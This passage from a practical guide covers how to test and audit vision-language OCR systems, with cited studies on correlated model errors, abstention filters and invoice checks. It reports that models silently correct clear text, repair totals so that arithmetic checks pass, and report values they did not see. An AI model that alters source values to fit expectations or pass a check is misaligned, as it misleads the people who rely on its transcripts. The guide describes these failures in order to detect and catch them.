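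Artificial pages can also make a system look safer than it is. On clean images, the ten openly available models that Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested corrected at most 10.4% of false equations. The researchers also tried 232 handwritten solutions, mostly photographed, each with one wrong whole number after an equals sign. The models wrote the correct number in 7 to 32% of these readings. Misreading can't explain much of this, because all ten models together wrote a different wrong number equally far from the one on the page only three times. The photographs may not explain the higher rates, because the solutions also gave the models more context than a single equation does. The errors in the solutions, like the false equations, were introduced on purpose.

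The best answer is to test a sample of natural errors as well. Two people first read a few hundred ordinary pages and list every mistake they find. They shouldn't find mistakes by comparing several systems' outputs, because that would miss any typo that every system corrects. The systems then read the same pages, and the tester scores how each system handled the listed mistakes in the same four ways.

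Suppose a system corrects three of 75 planted typos (4%) but ten of 50 natural ones (20%). The planted typos were evidently too easy to copy. The tester can replace them with typos from the list, planted in other pages, and rerun the test. If the two rates are similar, the planted typos are probably realistic enough, and their larger number gives a more precise estimate.

Naturally occurring errors aren't enough to test a system, because carefully edited documents contain few errors and the most dangerous ones are rare in any document. A sample of 50 from a clinic might include 40 misspellings, a few wrong dates and no doses that are ten times too high. The clinic will have to add such dosing errors to its test documents to see how the system handles them.

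## Checking transcripts in use

Once a system is reading real invoices, nobody has a correct text to score it against. An office can still find many errors by having two systems read each page and comparing the results, or by checking whether the numbers add up. Both checks are good at catching random misreadings but often miss silent corrections, because a second language model may make the same correction, and a corrected total will add up. A person therefore still needs to check the most important values against the scan.

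### Two readings of 10,000 fields

Suppose an office uses two systems to extract 10,000 fields, such as dates, names and amounts, and each gets 0.5% of them wrong, or 50 fields. If the errors are independent, the expected number of fields that both systems get wrong is

10,000 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.25

A program that compares the two readings would then expose almost every error, and a person would need to check only about 100 fields.

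In practice, errors tend to overlap, because a faint digit is hard for any reader and two language models may both prefer the more common spelling of a name. If the second system shares 40% of the first one's 50 errors, both are wrong on 20 fields, 80 times as many as before. When both give the same wrong answer in those fields, such as "Michaela" for "Michaella", the program misses all 20. It flags only the other 60 errors, 30 from each system.

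Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for how often two readers are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate readers fail on exactly the same fields. In the example, ρ is about 0.4. The first term accounts for 0.25 of the 20 shared errors and the second for the rest. So when both readers are accurate, the number of shared errors depends almost entirely on the correlation.

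Using models from different developers may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open language models judge true and false statements, and trained small classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal state. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They call the benefit "largely illusory". It may be larger for OCR, because their classifiers were wrong so often that chance alone explained about half of the shared errors. If two OCR models each misread 0.5% of fields, the same drop in correlation would cut the shared errors in 10,000 fields from about 18 to 13.

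*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. It also reports that accurate models' errors are more alike than those of weak models. A buyer who pays two vendors may therefore get models that make many of the same errors.

Pairing a VLM with a traditional OCR program is safer. The traditional programs that Lee and colleagues tested corrected none of the scrambled words, so if a VLM turns a printed "Recieved" into "Received", the OCR program's output will probably differ and the comparison will flag the word. But the OCR program has to be fairly accurate. If it got 5% of fields wrong, it would produce about 500 flags, mostly for its own mistakes, and a clerk who keeps finding that the VLM was right will stop looking carefully.

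*Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) scores a whole output by how well VLMs agree on it. On 1,000 real PDF pages, comparing two readings sorted pages by quality better than asking a model to judge one reading, with F1 scores of 48 to 51 against 36 to 40. The method assumes that models agree on correct readings and differ on wrong ones. Many misreadings do differ, but two models with the same language prior can produce the same wrong word. A whole-page score also hardly changes when one digit differs, so an office should compare important fields one by one.

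For decades, people who type up clinical trial data have checked their work by having a second person enter the same data and then settling any disagreements. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008. The error rate was 0.29% when one person entered the data and 0.14% when two did. If typists' errors were independent, two people would both be wrong on less than 0.001% of fields. The two rates don't measure shared errors directly, because they come from different studies and mistakes can also enter when someone settles a disagreement. But they suggest that a second reading may only halve the errors.

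*The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* describes a vaccine trial in the Philippines that stored two typists' entries in separate databases so that the second entry didn't depend on the first. In the Brazilian survey reported in *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil*, health workers typed in the answers from each questionnaire, and other staff scanned the same sheets with software that detects marked boxes. The team settled disagreements by looking at the paper. An office that uses two reading systems can likewise store their outputs separately and choose systems that use different methods.

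### When the second reader sees the first reading

Many systems give a VLM the page image and a draft from an OCR program, and ask it to fix the draft. This can produce a better text, but because the model has seen the draft, its agreement with the draft is not an independent check.

*When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (Farazi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on 1,334 images of single lines from historical manuscripts. Tesseract had a CER of 69.2%, and a small Qwen model reading the images alone had 70.4%. Giving Qwen Tesseract's draft along with the image lowered its CER to 60.6%. The researchers then paired each image with the draft of a different line. Although the prompt described the draft as noisy and told the model to examine the image, Qwen's CER rose to 81.6%, worse than with no draft.

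Correct drafts influenced the model too. In 71.4% of lines, its output was closer to Tesseract's draft than its unaided reading had been. Although the draft improved results on average, it made 44.2% of lines noticeably worse and only 36.4% noticeably better. On another collection, in the Maghribi script of North Africa, Qwen with Tesseract's draft had a CER of 75.8%, worse than Qwen alone (63.9%) or Tesseract alone (72.2%).

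A text with 60% of its characters wrong is barely usable, and clearer pages or stronger models might resist a bad draft better. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* includes two recent commercial models. It gave four VLMs the drafts of two other programs, Tesseract and UTRNet, a recogniser trained on printed Urdu. These are the average CERs on 2,465 handwritten lines:

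| Model | Image alone | With Tesseract's draft (CER 72.2%) | With UTRNet's draft (CER 30.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6% | 59.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.6% | 48.3% | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.6% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17.2% | 16.1% | 14.1% |

Tesseract's poor draft did no harm on average here, and UTRNet's helped every model. UTRNet's draft nearly halved Qwen2.5-VL's error rate, but the model's output was still slightly worse than the draft itself. It made 41.7% of UTRNet's lines worse and 40.4% better. Presumably it copied most of the draft and added mistakes of its own. An office that compared the two outputs would see a lot of agreement and learn very little from it.

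Neither study counted how often a model repeated a specific error from its draft, so these figures don't show how much independence is lost. It is clear enough that some is lost, which fits Mahfouz's audit, where contract-reading models kept relying on altered transcripts even though they had access to the page. Each system should read the page before it sees any other reading. An office that wants the combined text can produce it afterwards, as long as it compares the two original readings.

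### Check digits, totals and plausible ranges

Some errors break a rule that a simple program can test. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, is a check digit, chosen so that multiplying the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results gives a multiple of 10. For 9780306406157, the sum is 100. If a model misreads the first 6 as an 8, the sum is 102 and the program flags the number.

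This rule catches any single wrong digit but can't show which digit is wrong. Changing any one of the 13 digits to a suitable value would make the number valid again, but only one of those changes restores the number on the book. So a model that adjusts the number until it passes will probably produce a valid ISBN for something else.

Totals work in a similar way. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives this rule for invoices:

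total ≈ subtotal + tax + fees − discount

Here is an invented invoice that breaks it:

```
12 brass hinges @ 4.50       54.00
 4 door handles @ 9.00       36.00
Subtotal                     90.00
Tax at 20%                   18.00
Total                       118.00
```

The subtotal of 90.00 and the tax of 18.00 are right, but they add up to 108.00, and the transcript gives the total as 118.00. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* notes that a failed check may reflect a mistake in the document itself, so a clerk has to look at the scan. If the scan showed 108.00, the system would have misread it, and the clerk should correct the transcript. Here the scan shows 118.00, so the clerk should leave the transcript as it is and call the supplier, who may have added wrongly or charged 10.00 for delivery and forgotten to list it.

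What the office notices depends on what the two readers write:

| First reading | Second reading | Do they agree? | Does the total add up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118.00 | 118.00 | Yes | No | The clerk checks the scan and calls the supplier |
| 118.00 | 108.00 | No | Only in the second | The clerk checks the scan and calls the supplier |
| 108.00 | 108.00 | Yes | Yes | Nobody looks, and the office pays 10.00 less than the supplier billed |

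In the last row, both models repaired the total, so the invoice passes both checks. A developer who sends failed values back to the model and asks it to try again until the sum works can make this more likely, because changing a number is the easiest way to comply. If a field has to be reread, the system should send the model a crop of that field and not mention the failed sum.

A prompt can also make two fields agree. The prompt in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a study of automatic processing of financial documents, tells the model to copy each value exactly as printed. But if an invoice has only one total, the prompt requires the model to enter it as both the gross total and the amount due. A check that the two fields match would then pass even though the page shows only one figure.

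A program can catch a repaired total by searching for it on the page, since 108.00 isn't printed anywhere on this invoice. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) recommends locating every extracted value in the source, and treats failure to find one as the strongest sign that it was invented. With a scan, the program has to search a transcript, which should come from the other reading system. The method also accepts near matches when the formatting differs, which is risky for amounts because 108.00 and 118.00 differ in only one of six characters.

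*Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) lets the two sides of a sum differ by 0.5% to allow for rounding. This tolerance would catch the error in the example, but on an invoice for 10,000 it would miss a difference of up to 50. A limit of a few cents is usually enough for rounding. The method also skips a rule when one of its fields has no value, so an office should count skipped rules separately from rules that passed.

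A corrected amount, like any suggested correction, belongs in a separate record. *Skill2Env* (2026), which describes a method for generating practice tasks for AI agents, includes an invoice that charges 1,435 euros for 5 items at 285 euros each, which should total 1,425 euros. The agent has to keep the billed amount and enter the 10-euro correction separately.

### Letting a system decline to answer

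A system that can't read something should pass it to a person. *Confidence Prediction for Lexicon-Free OCR* (2018) describes the usual last step in industrial OCR as paying someone to type whatever the software rejected. Buyers judged such software by how much it could process alone while keeping errors below an agreed limit.

VLMs seldom decline to transcribe text unless developers build in that option. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested models on many of the world's writing systems, most of which they couldn't read. On average they produced text in the wrong script 68.4% of the time and returned no text 6.0% of the time, although one model, dots.ocr, returned no text 42.1% of the time. A program can catch wrong-script output by checking that the text is in the expected script. In the Urdu study, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to transcribe five of the 2,465 lines, and the researchers agreed that all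 five were unusually hard to read. Given its 26.6% error rate on the rest, it evidently guessed at many others.

Developers can train a model to put uncertainty tags around doubtful words. A customer who can't retrain the model can put a separate program after it to accept or withhold each answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, built one that works as follows:

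1. Make four more versions of the image by shifting, cropping or rescaling it slightly, and have the same model read all five with the same prompt.
2. Discard any reading that is too long for the text in the image. Withhold the answer if fewer than three readings remain.
3. Find the most common reading. Withhold the answer if there is a tie or if fewer than half of the remaining readings match it exactly.
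4. Calculate how much the readings differ from the most common one, as a share of their length. Withhold the answer if the average is above 40%.
5. Otherwise, release the most common reading.

Suppose the five readings of a price are 4.50, 4.50, 4.50, 4.80 and 450. Three match, and the average difference is 10%, so the program releases 4.50. Its strictest setting would withhold this price because it requires at least 90% of the readings to match, which here means all five. An accounts department should probably use that setting, since differing readings of a price are a good reason to look at the page.

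Gong and colleagues tested three models on IIIT5K, a set of 3,000 small images of words. With the standard setting, they got these results:

| Model | CER if every answer is released | Share of answers released | CER of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 110.5% | 89.5% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.4% | 94.9% | 3.7% |
| GLM-OCR | 6.3% | 95.7% | 4.0% |

LLaVA-Phi3 improved so much mainly because it sometimes wrote long passages that weren't in the image, and the program withheld nearly all of them. Still, only 77% of its released answers were exactly right, compared with 13% of those withheld. GLM-OCR, the only one of the three models built for reading text, improved less. A simpler method using GLM-OCR's own probabilities lowered its character error rate to 4.4% while releasing a similar share of answers. Reading each image five times also took 4.5 times as long as reading it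 once.

The test used single words and short pieces of text, so it is weak evidence about full pages. The program also checks only whether an answer is stable, which is a more serious limitation for anyone worried about silent correction. If a model writes "Received" for a clear "Recieved" because it expects that spelling, moving the image by a few pixels probably won't change its answer, so all five readings will match and the program will release the correction.

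### Filtering invented values

A language model can also screen the answers after the reading model has written them. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, studied models that report information as if they had seen it when the evidence in the image is damaged or absent. They built DocHallu, a set of 2,671 pairs of original and damaged document images, and found that every model they tested did this, more often with numbers than with words. The researchers' analysis suggests that the errors tend to start in the vision encoder and can grow as the model writes its answer.

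Filtering with a language model reduced users' exposure to invented content by 36% on average, and by 88% in the best case. At the average rate, 64 of every 100 invented values would still reach users. The filter is useful as an extra check, but it misses far too much to replace a person for amounts or doses. An office that tries one should also count the correct values it blocks, because blocking every value would reduce exposure by 100%.

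These figures are for guesses at damaged text, not corrections of clear print. A language model that sees only the transcript has no evidence that "Received" is an error, and one that also sees the page may make the same correction itself.

### A review routine

An office can combine these checks into a routine with four parts.

Anyone using transcripts should keep the unaltered scan and the unedited output of each reading system. Anything produced later, such as a combined text or a cleaned-up version, should go in a separate file.

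**Each field should link to its place on the page.** The software should record the page number and the rectangle that contains the value, so that a reviewer can see it with one click. Traditional OCR programs return these positions as they read. If the software can't locate a value, a reviewer should check that value.

**A person should check doubtful and high-stakes values.** A value is doubtful if readings of it disagree, if it breaks a rule, or if the system withheld an answer. High-stakes values, such as totals, doses and account numbers, should go to a person even if they pass every check, because shared errors and repaired totals pass too. The example with 10,000 fields had 60 disagreements, so if another 200 fields are high-stakes, a person has to look at about 260.

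The reviewer should type what the scan shows before seeing either system's answer. Garza and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which people inspecting by eye made errors 16 to 30% of the time. If a reviewer missed that share of the 60 disagreements, 10 to 18 errors would remain. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a study of four drug trials, also recommends entering data twice rather than checking it by eye.

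Spot checks of the remaining fields can easily miss errors that the systems share. If 20 shared errors lie among 9,940 fields on which the systems agree, a random sample of 300 has slightly less than an even chance of containing one of them. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check about 1,400. A seeded-error test reveals the same weakness with much less work, so it is worth repeating whenever the supplier changes the model.

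**Log every change.** Record the old value, the new one, who or what changed it, when and why. Include the version of each reading system, so that if one turns out to have a fault, the office can find the documents it read. The entry for the invoice above might look like this:

```
Field:            total, page 1, bottom right
First reading:    118.00
Second reading:   108.00
Clerk typed:      118.00
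Transcript:       118.00
Query:            90.00 + 18.00 = 108.00
Supplier's reply: addition error, new invoice sent
Amount approved:  108.00
```
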